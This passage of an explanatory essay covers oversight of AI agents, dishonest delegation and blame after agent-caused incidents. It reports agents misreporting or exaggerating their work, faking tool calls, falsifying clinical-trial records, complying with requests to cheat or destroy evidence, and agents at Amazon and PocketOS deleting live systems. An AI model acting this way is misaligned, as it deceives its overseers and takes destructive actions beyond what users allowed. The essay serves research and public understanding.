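In the last study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the participant to the steps and screenshots that supported it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

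| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size (Hedges' g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

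Hedges' g divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary, and corrects slightly for small samples. When participants caught an error, they were 41 seconds faster with the new interface. Their times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, so:

(230 − 271) / 62 ≈ −0.66

The correction, applied to the unrounded figures, gives −0.65. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

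A 95% interval gives roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data. For the speed of catching errors, it runs from a large improvement to a slight slowdown, so the new interface may not have helped. Of these effects, only the rise in confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats answers from the same person as independent.

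In this small sample, the new interface slightly improved accuracy but did not help participants catch more errors. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with it and 35 with the ordinary trace, and the published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both cases. The difference arose because participants wrongly rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. Participants who missed an error were also more confident when they used the new interface.

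The green ticks may be part of the reason, because a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as complete still got one. The researchers had prepared the new display by hand, following the agent's own account. A real product would have to generate the ticks automatically, which could add more mistakes. Participants in the study could also redo the task themselves in a browser, but several said they wouldn't bother to do that in everyday life.

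### Where checking breaks down

People who know the subject and can see all of an agent's work might find it easier to catch its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who could program in Python six short tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. Some of the agent's code was correct, some had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and some had a defect that the tests didn't detect. The researchers told participants in advance that the tests covered only basic functions.

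Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they left in place (79%). They were about as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so an employer would learn little by asking reviewers how sure they are.

One task, about billing, resembles the manager's work. The agent had to total a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't expose this error, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero.

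The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect. The 43 failures break down like this:

- In 6 cases, participants relied on the supplied tests alone.
- In 23, they made only a general check, such as asking the agent to look over its own code.
- In 5, they tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
- In 5, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.
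- In 4, they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

Two-thirds of the failures therefore happened before the participant had examined any particular way the code could go wrong, even though the code was on the screen the whole time. A clearer display might have helped the five people who misread the evidence, but most of the others needed a better question to ask about the code.

Skill seems to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on the others, but some of that time presumably went on the repair.

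A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If the effect holds up, people overseeing a fairly reliable agent would be less careful when most of its mistakes occur, because those mistakes will follow a run of successes.

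The overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task. The study can't establish how many errors programmers miss at work, but it shows that people can check an agent's output and feel confident without having tested what matters.

### When the agent's report is wrong

Agents also misreport their own work, which can keep an error out of the record. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had handled delegated tasks. They sorted 6,623 reported failures into 23 categories and seven groups. The largest groups were wasting resources or stopping at the wrong time (29.0%) and not following instructions or plans (26.8%). Misrepresentation was third, at 17.3%, ahead of exceeding the user's authority,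 at 15.7%.

More than half of the misrepresentation reports concerned an agent's account of its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged, although it had reported otherwise.

These percentages measure complaints, not how often agents fail. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, the most common ones didn't match the most frequent complaints on Reddit. The users also rated how serious and how noticeable each kind of failure was. The more serious they rated a failure, the less noticeable they tended to rate it (a correlation of −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). They rated misreported actions, among other failures, as both serious and hard to notice.

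People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who had only imagined it. Familiarity may make failures less frightening, but a simpler explanation is that people can't report failures they never noticed. Surveys of users will therefore tend to make failures look easier to catch than they are.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by checking agents' reports against their traces. Of 435 reports sampled from real conversations between developers and coding agents, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the trace contradicted or didn't support. One agent reported that a new version of a program was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the old version.

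Most of these agents hadn't invented their work. In a separate set of 339 unfaithful claims that agents later admitted to, 69% exaggerated the results of real work. For example, an agent might edit one form and report that the whole page was finished. Other claims got simple facts wrong. One agent told its user that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, when it had added 4, for a total of 10. A report such as "I found and merged 14 duplicate suppliers" could exaggerate what the agent did or give the wrong number.

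Reports can also mislead by leaving things out. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as a company's billing code, in which the researchers had planted defects. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The researchers chose demanding tasks because simpler ones didn't reliably produce this behaviour, so the rates probably don't apply to everyday work.

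Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77%, but their work can still be safer for oversight than work with a false report, because users would know that somebody still had to look at the rest.

*AgentSWE* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared coding agents' final reports with the record of their actions. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion was wrong. These numbers are small, but they suggest that users should trust an agent more when it says the work is unfinished than when it says the work is complete.

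A trace is usually better evidence than the agent's report, because it includes the commands that ran and their results. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses an OpenAI model to compare the two. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to find them. The evidence was often in the trace, even if few people would have had time to find it.

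Traces have a similar problem with omissions, however, because they list what the agent did, and the error may be something it failed to do, such as check the suppliers' tax numbers. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies asked for displays that showed what the agent had looked for but not found. One complained that they could check individual facts but couldn't tell whether the agent had searched thoroughly.

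Agents can also falsify traces. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Those agents expected somebody to inspect their traces for scoring. An accounting agent has less reason to fake its traces, but the example is a good reason to keep the log where the agent can't edit it.

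### Stated reasoning

Some traces include the reasoning a model writes before it acts, often called its chain of thought. This can be the easiest part to read, because it is in ordinary language. The written reasoning may not be what produced the action, even though it seems to explain why the agent merged the Calders, which a list of commands can't do.

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged the hints they had used less than 20% of the time. These models were still more faithful than models without reasoning training. The figure comes from questions with planted hints, so it doesn't measure how often an agent's explanations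 are false.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents generally carried out the decisions they stated, but those decisions didn't always follow from their own reasoning. For example, an agent might write that firms with different tax numbers are separate businesses, and then decide to merge two of them. A reader who found the reasoning sensible could easily miss that the decision didn't follow from it. The study also found that one crude way of extracting an agent's stated conclusion changed the measured rate of inconsistency about tenfold, so a single percentage for such mismatches may be unreliable.

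A model's written reasoning has some value. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews evidence that it influences the answer more when a problem needs a lot of computation and when developers have trained the model specifically to reason. But the paper describes the faithfulness of this reasoning as a very unstable signal. *Lie to Me* (2026) discusses work in which models appeared faithful but were still hard to monitor because their reasoning left out important factors. How often this happened varied sharply between model families.

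If an agent writes "these two firms have different tax numbers, but I'll merge them anyway", a manager who reads it should stop the merge. The manager learns much less from a sensible explanation, because the model could have written it whether or not the merge was right. Passi and Singh go further and call an agent's own narration a poor, and possibly harmful, substitute for reliable records.

### How much an overseer has to see

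People can oversee an agent only if they can understand some of what it is doing. If nobody can tell that the agent is about to combine two firms, nobody can prevent it except by luck or by stopping everything. But the overseer doesn't have to understand most of the trace. Ryo's graph showed him whether the analysis still resembled a walking fly. Yang and colleagues' detector reads the trace, so a person needs to understand only its alarms.

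Checking only results, such as whether every supplier gets paid, works when mistakes show up quickly and are easy to reverse. But the electricians' complaint arrives weeks late, and the fly experiment shows that a faulty method can produce an acceptable result by chance.

A legible display doesn't meet the other conditions. A manager who sees two different bank accounts also needs a way to undo the merge before the next payment, enough time to look, and a reason to care about the electricians. People can fail to recognise an error even when the display shows it, as programmers did in the five cases where they had evidence of a defect in front of them. A display that looks thorough can do harm if it makes people surer of a wrong answer, which seems to have happened with the green ticks.

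This makes it hard to judge oversight by inspecting the interface or asking overseers how confident they are. A more direct test is to plant known mistakes and count how many the overseer catches. Sterz and colleagues recommend showing overseers such errors in training, because practice can make real ones easier to spot. An employer could add a few false duplicates to a copy of the supplier list and ask the manager to review the agent's work. If the manager approves most of the mistaken merges, the business doesn't yet have effective oversight, even if the screen is clear.

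## How the form of an instruction changes what people ask for

The office manager who typed "Remove the duplicate suppliers" wasn't trying to do anything dishonest. But the way a program takes instructions can affect whether people ask it for something dishonest.

Suppose the business has fallen behind with its bills, and the owner wants none overdue by Friday. The manager could tell the agent, "Move the due date of every overdue bill to next month", which is an order to falsify the books, or could type "Get our overdue bills to zero by Friday" and leave the method to the agent. The agent might change the same dates either way, but a manager who would never order the falsification might be willing to type the goal.

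### Four ways to report a die roll

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, grouped into four main studies, on how people instruct machines when they can earn more by cheating. Most used a standard test of honesty in which participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each number, earning one cent for a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

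The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program through one of three interfaces. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest.

Some participants had to write rules telling the program which number to report for each face of the die. To cheat, they had to enter a false number themselves, such as 6 for a roll of 1. About 75% of this group asked for honest reports.

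Other participants chose training data from three sets of examples. In one set the reports matched the die rolls, in another they were sometimes higher, and in the third they were always 6. Participants could cheat by picking examples that contained false numbers, without stating one themselves. About half picked the set with accurate reports.

The vaguest interface was a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and none of the labels referred to misreporting a die roll. Only about 15% of participants chose "maximize accuracy".

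That last figure depends on a strict definition, because the researchers counted every other setting as at least partial cheating. The program turned the dial setting into a total between 35 and 60 cents. If the six steps were even, each was worth about 4 cents, and someone who moved the dial one notch may have seen this as a compromise rather than a lie. But the pattern held when the researchers measured the size of the reports instead of sorting people into categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

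People also seem to have known roughly what they were asking for. When a separate group looked at the training data, their most common prediction of what each version of the program would do was correct. So the vaguer interfaces seem to have worked by sparing people from having to say what they wanted, rather than by confusing them.

Another study had 801 participants, and those offered an interface could report the rolls themselves instead. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when the interface was vaguer, but about half delegated whichever interface they had. Those who delegated were about as honest as the people who had been given no choice. People in these experiments therefore took advantage of vagueness but did not seek it out.

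### Asking in words

Most agents take instructions in sentences, so the dial may exaggerate the problem. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for a chatbot and for a human assistant. By the writers' own account, 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, which is close to the rate for explicit rules and far below the rate for the dial. Independent readers put the figure at 40%, so some writers may have been hinting at cheating or playing down what they had meant. People asked for about as much cheating from machines as from humans.

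The researchers passed the instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 people, who could earn a bonus by doing what the writer wanted. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's own summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, GPT-4 carried out 93% of requests to cheat as much as possible, while people carried out 42%. In a tax game, where participants declared their earnings and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross, the figures were 61% for GPT-4 and 26% for people.

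A manager who hints to a colleague that the overdue bills should disappear may get a refusal, or be asked what exactly they mean. If the manager gives the same hint to an agent that simply complies, they can get what they want without being refused or having to make the request explicit.

Warnings to the model helped, but the most effective warning was a sentence at the end of the user's own message that forbade misreporting the dice rolls. Someone who wants the agent to cheat is unlikely to add that sentence. General reminders about honesty worked on GPT-4, but the three more recent models still usually cheated.

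All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and later results vary widely. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) gave 16 models a simulated job monitoring messages at a bank. The chief executive, who appears to have injured a whistleblower, tells the agent to delete that employee's messages. Over ten runs each, seven models always complied and four never did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never complied, although it had carried out 98% of the requests to cheat at dice. A model's willingness to cheat in a small matter is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to a serious crime, at least in this one scenario.

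Agents can also cheat when nobody has asked them to. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025; latest results from 2026) tested 12 newer models on 40 tasks, each with a target that was hard to meet honestly. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30. It overwrote the lab results of 25 others who had just missed the cut-off and called the original values data entry errors.

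Rates of misconduct ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Newer models weren't always better. The rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5. These are stress tests with other models as judges, so they don't measure how often agents falsify records in ordinary use.

Each task came in two versions, one that demanded the result and one that only described how desirable it was. In 109 pairs the agent misbehaved in both versions, in 50 only when the prompt demanded the result, and in 30 only when it didn't. Softer wording therefore doesn't guarantee honest work. With some models, "Get our overdue bills to zero by Friday" could lead the agent to falsify due dates, even if the manager expected it to arrange payments.

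### Avoiding knowledge that creates an obligation

People may prefer vague instructions because they don't want to learn something that would oblige them to act differently. Economists call the freedom this gives them "moral wiggle room", after Dana, Weber and Kuang's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007). *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes their main experiment.

One participant, the decider, chooses how much money they and a stranger will receive. Option A pays the decider $6 and the stranger $1, and option B pays each of them $5. When deciders could see these amounts, 74% chose B.

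In another version, the decider's payments stayed the same, but there was a 50% chance that the stranger's were swapped, so that A paid the stranger $5 and B paid $1. Deciders could click a button for free to find out which payments applied. But 44% didn't click, and 86% of those took the $6. Among people who clicked and learned that A would leave the stranger with $1, 25% chose it.

For someone who hasn't clicked, A and B look equally good for the stranger, since each pays $3 on average:

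(1 + 5) / 2 = 3

A fair-minded person who clicks can always make sure the stranger gets $5, at an average cost to themselves of 50 cents. Taking the extra dollar without clicking seems harmless, but if anything is wrong with that choice, it is the failure to click.

The result has held up well. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009), a comment on the original paper, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, found that about 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have obtained. According to Medical Xpress (2023), people were 15.6 percentage points more likely to be generous when the researchers told them the consequences than when they could remain ignorant.

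Vu and colleagues found evidence that some people avoid the information to protect their image of themselves as generous. Spiekermann offers a more charitable explanation: some people may sincerely think fairness demands sacrifices only when they know their choice would hurt someone. They would be following a lenient rule rather than looking for an excuse, although they would still need a reason for not clicking.

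People also seem to act more selfishly when they share a decision. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a blog post about the Dana experiments, describes a version in which a third person lost out only if two others both chose selfishly. Each of the two was then much more likely to choose the selfish option. A manager who sets a goal and an agent that picks the method divide a decision in a similar way.

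The comparison with the die-roll task is imperfect. Dana's deciders avoided learning a fact, while the people using the dial had seen the rolls and could guess what "maximize profit" would do, but avoided putting it into words. A user can do both by giving an agent a vague goal and then not opening its trace.

### Feeling less like the author of an act

Honesty fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote explicit rules, a drop that Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected. Ambiguity doesn't explain it, since a person who writes a rule to report a die roll of 1 as a 6 is explicitly asking for a false report. One possible explanation is that automation weakens the sense of agency, which is the feeling of causing an act and its effects. Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead researchers, says that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions".

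Direct evidence for this is mixed. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on when drivers would take back control of a self-driving car. The more they trusted the car, the less likely they were to stay aware of the situation. They generally said they accepted responsibility, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take over. The problem looks more like misplaced trust than a lost sense of authorship.

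PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* reports an experiment in which people shared responsibility with an artificial partner called Bobby, even though they knew it was only a program. Yet temporal binding became stronger when Bobby could also act, which suggests that people felt a greater sense of agency. Researchers often use temporal binding as an indirect measure of agency because an action and its result seem closer together in time when people feel they caused the result.

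Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, and found no clear pattern. People made similar requests to humans and machines, which also suggests that delegation itself may matter more than automation. In the tax game, though, they asked machines for slightly more cheating, intending machines to declare 82.9% of income and human assistants to declare 85.0%. A simpler explanation for the drop in honesty under explicit rules is that people could cheat by filling in one form rather than telling up to ten separate lies.

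The evidence that people avoid inconvenient knowledge is much stronger than the evidence that automation makes them feel less like the authors of their actions. This matters for responsibility because people who avoid knowledge could usually have acted differently, whereas people may not choose to feel less like authors, though they can still be responsible for the act.

### When vagueness excuses the user

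If the manager types "Get our overdue bills to zero" because they would rather not know how the agent will do it, their ignorance of the false due dates is a weak excuse. They chose not to know, much like the deciders who didn't press the button, and they can be blamed for the false dates because of that earlier choice. A useful test is whether the manager would have been willing to order the false dates explicitly. If not, and they suspected the agent would enter them anyway, the vague wording only hid what they were prepared to accept.

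But people usually give vague instructions for a more innocent reason, which is that typing a goal is quick. The manager gained nothing from confusing the two Calders and had no suspicion to suppress. A short instruction can still be careless, but it would be unfair to assume that every user who sets a goal is trying to avoid blame.

Some users have no way to instruct an agent more precisely, but this excuses them only if the interface also prevents them from asking for something acceptable. Most of the people assigned to the dial in the opening study don't have this excuse. They hadn't chosen the interface, couldn't opt out, and couldn't write a rule, but they could have asked for honest reports by choosing the "maximize accuracy" setting.

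A single button marked "Clean up suppliers" might do that. A manager who knows there are two Calders can't exclude them, and one who doesn't know how the button works can't tell that they need to. The manager could still tidy the list by hand, unless the employer requires them to use the agent. Köbis and colleagues recommend always letting people choose not to delegate. In both the written die-roll study and the tax study, 74% of participants said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future.

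Even when users can type anything into a text box, they need to know which details the agent requires to give a precise instruction. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 69 software maintenance tasks, each in 32 wordings that left different things unclear. The instructions were benign, and the agents ran without asking for approval. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent and model, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. Unclear references, such as "the old one" when several items fitted, were the main reason they picked the wrong target.

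Spiekermann argues that people have a duty to seek evidence when it is easy to get and likely to lead to a better result. Comparing two tax numbers is easy, but the manager had no particular reason to do it without knowing that the agent matched suppliers by name alone. If the agent had stopped to ask, "These two firms have the same name but different tax numbers. Should I merge them?", the manager would have had the missing detail, and replying "Just sort it out" would have been a choice not to look.

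## Who is blamed when an agent causes harm

A manager who tells an agent "Just sort it out" may deserve some of the blame for what it does next. But whether people actually blame the manager, the employer or the agent's maker depends partly on who gets to describe what happened. After two recent incidents, the people and companies involved gave conflicting accounts.

### The Kiro outage

Amazon makes and sells Kiro, a coding agent, and presses its own staff to use it. In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let Kiro make changes to a live system. According to the Financial Times's sources, as reported in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the software ran. The system was down for 13 hours.

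The sources also described two earlier human decisions. AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer operating it, so the agent had the engineer's permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

Amazon blames "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. It says the interruption was brief and extremely limited, affecting only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one region. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems customers use.

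Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro was involved but calls its involvement a coincidence. It also calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", yet its statement to The Decoder refers to safeguards it added after "these events". Press reports differ on which agent was involved in the second incident. The Decoder names Amazon Q Developer, while Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* names Kiro.

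Amazon adds that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default, but this seems to depend on the version and the action. According to Kiro's *Autopilot*, a help page updated in May 2026, the default mode in the code editor can change files and run commands "without asking for approval at each step". According to another page of Kiro's documentation, Kiro asks for approval before every command by default. These pages don't show what the engineer saw in December. AWS's internal report might, but according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the company never made it public.

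### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent called Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day. As Crane explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it happened like this:

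1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the software, when it ran into a login problem.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. To do this it looked for an API token, a digital key that lets programs give Railway instructions, and found one in an unrelated file.
4. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes.
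5. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the live data and the backups stored with it, without asking anyone to confirm.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding the rest from payment records and emails when Railway recovered the data on Sunday.

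Crane blames Cursor, which advertised guardrails against destructive actions, and Railway, which he says gave no warning of what the token could do. Railway first replied that its software had honoured a properly authenticated request, as it would for any script. But Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also concedes on Railway's behalf that people who deleted a volume through its dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same request from a program had no such delay. Railway has since added one. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a similar statement.

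Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower ones existed, although "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Both may be partly right, because the tokens Abdelwahab describes limit which projects a program can reach, whereas Crane wanted to limit what it could do there. A token issued to manage the live project's domains, and confined to that project, might still have let a program delete the live database.

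Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane thought these had been lost with the database. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site, and that the old route the agent used only made the backups look unavailable.

How the agent got access is also in dispute. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted" a token with full permissions (Leib 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The Freedom of the Press Foundation likewise partly blames the loss on a decision to give an agent access to production. But Crane and Abdelwahab both write that the agent found the token. Leaving a token where an agent can find it may be careless, but it is different from deciding to give the agent access.

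### Who could have prevented each incident

| | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the default? | Amazon, which says Kiro asks before acting | Cursor for the agent's approvals; Railway for immediate deletion and for the broad token that was easiest to create |
| Who granted access? | Amazon gave the engineer a broad role, and the agent worked under it | PocketOS created and stored the token; Railway determined what it could do |
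| Who could see the action coming? | The engineer, if Kiro displayed the step first | Nobody at PocketOS, on Crane's account |
| Who could have stopped it? | The engineer, if Kiro paused; a second reviewer, if Amazon had required one | Cursor, with a guardrail that worked; Railway, with a confirmation or a delay; PocketOS, by keeping the token out of the agent's reach |

The engineer's mistake depends on the "ifs" in the table. If Kiro displayed the deletion and waited, the engineer made a bad decision, but if it didn't, the mistake was letting it work unattended. Crane's account has a similar gap, because he doesn't say whether his team had allowed Cursor to run commands without approval.

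Amazon's best argument is that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". An engineer with that role could have deleted the environment by hand. A narrower role would have prevented the outage however badly the agent reasoned, so whoever set up the role is an obvious person to question. Talk of a rogue AI could also lead people to excuse an employer's careless access controls.

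But the argument shows only that a person could have done the damage, and as Gizmodo points out, no person did. The office manager could also use the same login to merge the two Calders by hand, but a manager who pays both firms wouldn't do it. Abdelwahab similarly says of PocketOS that people know staging and production are different even when the software treats them alike, but an agent often doesn't. Permissions that are safe enough for an experienced engineer may therefore be too broad for an agent working under the engineer's name.

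Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Even if the rate of mistakes per change is the same, an agent that makes many more changes will cause more outages.

"User error" also doesn't specify which user made the error. The engineer may not have known that the role was so broad, and somebody else may have configured it. Amazon provided the agent, deployed it and employed the user, so blaming a user instead of Kiro keeps the blame inside Amazon but protects a product that Amazon sells.

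Crane's position is different because he runs the company that used the agent. The AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page lists him as the deployer. On Railway's user forum, one reply to sungkhum's question *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* told readers they would be fine if they didn't keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did". The criticism is fair but limited. Crane could have foreseen that someone might misuse a stray key, but he says he had no idea that a key for managing domains could delete a database.

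### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the system. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account the roles are reversed, and the human takes the blame in a way that protects the technology.

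One of her cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, and more cooling water drained away. Backup pipes should have replaced the water, but someone had left a valve in the wrong position after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

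The operators couldn't see the water level directly. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "Primarily on Human Error" in a headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish draws attention to people further away. Designers had left important indicators out of the control room, managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe, and regulators had neglected valve maintenance.

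*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds the same pattern in current AI. If a medical chatbot recommends medicines that a patient shouldn't take, people blame the nurse whose job is to check its advice. Calling the nurse a "human in the loop" moves liability to the nurse while the provider disclaims responsibility.

One reply is that operators accept real duties. Nurses are supposed to catch dangerous prescriptions, whoever suggests them. Elish also discusses the safety driver in a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver's job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. It is hard to see the purpose of an operator's agreement to do one thing if people can't blame the operator for failing to do it.

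Elish agrees that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island undoubtedly led to the accident and made it worse, but she objects to treating those actions as the whole explanation. Blame isn't a fixed quantity, so people can fault both the operators for shutting off the pumps and the designers for a control room that misled the operators.

Even when people fail in a duty, blame is justified only for what they could have done with the information and power they had. The operators had a duty to keep the core cool, but shutting off the pumps made some sense given their readings. The Kiro engineers may have a weaker excuse. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". If so, whoever let the engineers skip the second approval could also have foreseen an outage.

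Crane's case shows that the nearest human doesn't always take the blame. His post had more than 6.8 million views within days, and Railway changed its product. An unnamed employee whose company attributes an outage to "user error" is much less able to respond.

### Experiments on dividing blame

Elish's argument is based on accidents and how people described them afterwards. Experiments can test whether people generally blame the nearest human, and in those run so far, blame has depended on what that human did.

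In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave about 160 people in Britain and the US a story in which an AI makes money by hacking bank accounts. In one version, the user told the AI to hack the accounts. In another, the user asked only for money, and the AI chose the method. In the last, the AI decided by itself to seek money and power. Participants rated blame from 0 to 100 separately for the user and the AI, so they could blame both heavily.

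| Who made the choices | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Leaving the method to the AI reduced the user's blame by 37 points. This gives people another reason to prefer vague instructions. Onlookers might, for example, place less blame on someone who used the vague dial in Köbis and colleagues' die-roll study.

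Participants blamed users about equally whether or not the users had asked for money. They may have thought that anyone who uses such a system shares responsibility for it, or they may have been unsure and chosen a number near the middle of the scale.

In other versions, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. Participants held the human more responsible than the AI for the same contribution. When the story included a developer, they rated the developer as a major cause and the user as less of one, but their rating of the AI didn't fall. If this carries over to real incidents, a report that leaves out the developer will make the user look more responsible.

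Judgments about teamwork seem closer to Elish's prediction. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) compared a person working with an AI to a person working with another person on the same task. When the two members shared moral responsibility, people assigned more of it to the human whose partner was an AI. This is compatible with Carro and Lagnado's results if people blame whoever clearly chose the wrong act, and blame the human when the choice was joint. In the office manager's case, people could blame either the agent, which picked the two Calders, or the manager, who approved the merge.

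Other research is just as mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reviews two earlier experiments on driving. In one, people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers made errors. In the other, people blamed automated drivers more. People may also judge blame and payment separately. In another experiment, they held developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. The mock-juror study also compares how people divide fault when they can and can't assign some to the AI. This matters because blaming the agent may be acceptable in conversation but not in court.

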